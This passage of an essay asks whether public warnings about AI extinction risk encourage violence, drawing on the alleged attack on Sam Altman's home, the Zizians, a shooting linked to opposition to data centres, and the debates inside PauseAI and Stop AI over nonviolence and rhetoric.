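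Groups that warn about AI condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, said that Moreno-Gama had never had a role in the group. He had joined its public online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI had flagged one as ambiguous. Stop AI, a separate protest group, said that he had once asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after somebody answered with a firm yes (quoted in Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

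Months before the attack, he had also told the producers of a podcast that he had considered attacking technology executives, according to Newsmax's *Altman Suspect Urged 'Luigi-ing' Tech CEOs* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. In a recorded interview, however, he said that he understood the frustration of people who advocated such things, but that "it's not practical". If the allegations are true, he later changed his mind or lost the ability to judge. In the interview he objected to the results of violence, and that kind of objection weakens when someone becomes more desperate.

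His case can't show how much the fear of extinction contributed. A person with psychosis may build delusions out of whatever frightens the people around him, as Taylor did with the ideas she encountered at MIRI. Without that fear, he might have stayed at home or become dangerous over something else. A trial may establish what he did and intended without establishing how much the fear contributed.

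### The Zizians

People who link AI pessimism to violence also mention the Zizians, a small group named after its leader, Ziz LaSota. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, calls the group cult-like and links it to six deaths. According to Abrams, LaSota became an extreme radical within the rationalist community, came to see AI as a threat to humanity and accepted violence as a way to stop it. Abrams adds that LaSota does not represent rationalists in general.

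The deaths don't fit an anti-AI campaign, since none of the dead was an AI developer. According to press reports, they were a landlord in a dispute with members of the group, the parents of one member, a US Border Patrol agent, and two associates of the group who died in violent confrontations. The group's members also held radical views about animal rights, an unusual theory about the two halves of the brain, and a belief that one should never give in to a threat, whatever the consequences of resisting.

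That last belief seems to explain what happened better than a forecast about AI does. Someone who treats every conflict as a test of whether they can be coerced may fight a landlord or a border agent to the death. Fear of extinction may still have mattered earlier, by bringing members together and convincing them that ordinary life was unimportant. Isolation and loyalty to a leader probably mattered too, and both are common in violent groups that have no interest in AI.

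### Whether warnings lead to violence

Abrams argues that people who expect the world to end become more willing to take and support extreme action. Islamic State used prophecies about the end of days to justify its brutality, and Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people in a bombing campaign that lasted nearly 20 years, believed he was saving humanity from technology. Abrams also points out that some of the most alarming statements about AI have come from the leaders of AI companies. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of the pessimists, told Goldman that when people like Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if it drives someone to extreme action. She thinks young and anxious followers can become radicalised even if nobody ever calls for violence.

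This has some support from the survey in which people who expected the world to end soon were more willing to accept measures such as martial law. But wanting a government to act forcefully is quite different from attacking someone. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is about 100 million adults, and almost none of them have committed violence because of that belief.

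Warnings about AI extinction could lead to more attacks even if nearly everyone who hears them remains peaceful. Suppose that hearing them raises a person's chance of attacking someone from one in 50 million to one in 10 million. If 50 million people hear them, the expected number of attacks rises from one to five. Nobody knows the real figures, and they will be hard to estimate because there are so few attacks.

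Other people have turned to violence over AI without any apparent fear of extinction. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son slept inside. The attacker left a note opposing data centres. Gibson had supported one in his district, where residents worried about water, electricity and pollution. Exame reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, counted both attacks as terrorism but found neither a link between them nor a coordinated campaign. Its main concern was that some opponents of AI might come to see violence as legitimate and necessary.

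To reach that point, a person has to believe both that AI is extremely dangerous and that private violence is a justified response. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it is easy to confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. He thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of the peaceful groups, but he also warned against ignoring them. The Luddites, nineteenth-century English textile workers, began breaking machines after nobody listened to their complaints about losing their livelihoods.

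People who sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone can't be expected to keep quiet because a few listeners might react violently. Their silence would leave the public and its representatives unable to do anything about the danger if it is real, and critics can show that the arguments are wrong only if those arguments are public. The expected-lives calculation is also less troubling here than in the case of violence, because saying what one believes to be true isn't a wrong that needs the prospect of saving 80 million lives to excuse it.

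But the duty to inform people justifies only honest warnings. A speaker who puts the risk at 10% and tells a crowd that everyone is about to die is exaggerating. Saying that AI developers are trying to destroy the world may also do more harm than a high estimate of the risk, because it portrays people who may be reckless or mistaken as deliberate murderers. After the attack, Altman wrote that fear about AI was justified, but asked people to tone down their rhetoric.

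Abrams wants the discussion to rest on facts instead of fear, though some of the facts are frightening. When a chief executive publicly agrees that there is about a 10% chance of everyone dying by the end of the decade, a journalist who reports it will worry some people. A responsible speaker can still give the date and the uncertainty, and explain what listeners can lawfully do.

Protest groups have had to work out their own limits. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's separate American organisation, says she expelled the two founders of Stop AI because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience. One of them, Sam Kirchner, later reportedly suggested that Stop AI abandon nonviolence, and allegedly assaulted one of its leaders during the argument. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its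 offices. He was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence.

Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's current leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". This can be hard in practice. A firm rule against talk of violence protects a forum and its other members, but Moreno-Gama stopped posting after the group told him its rule, so nobody there could argue with him any more.
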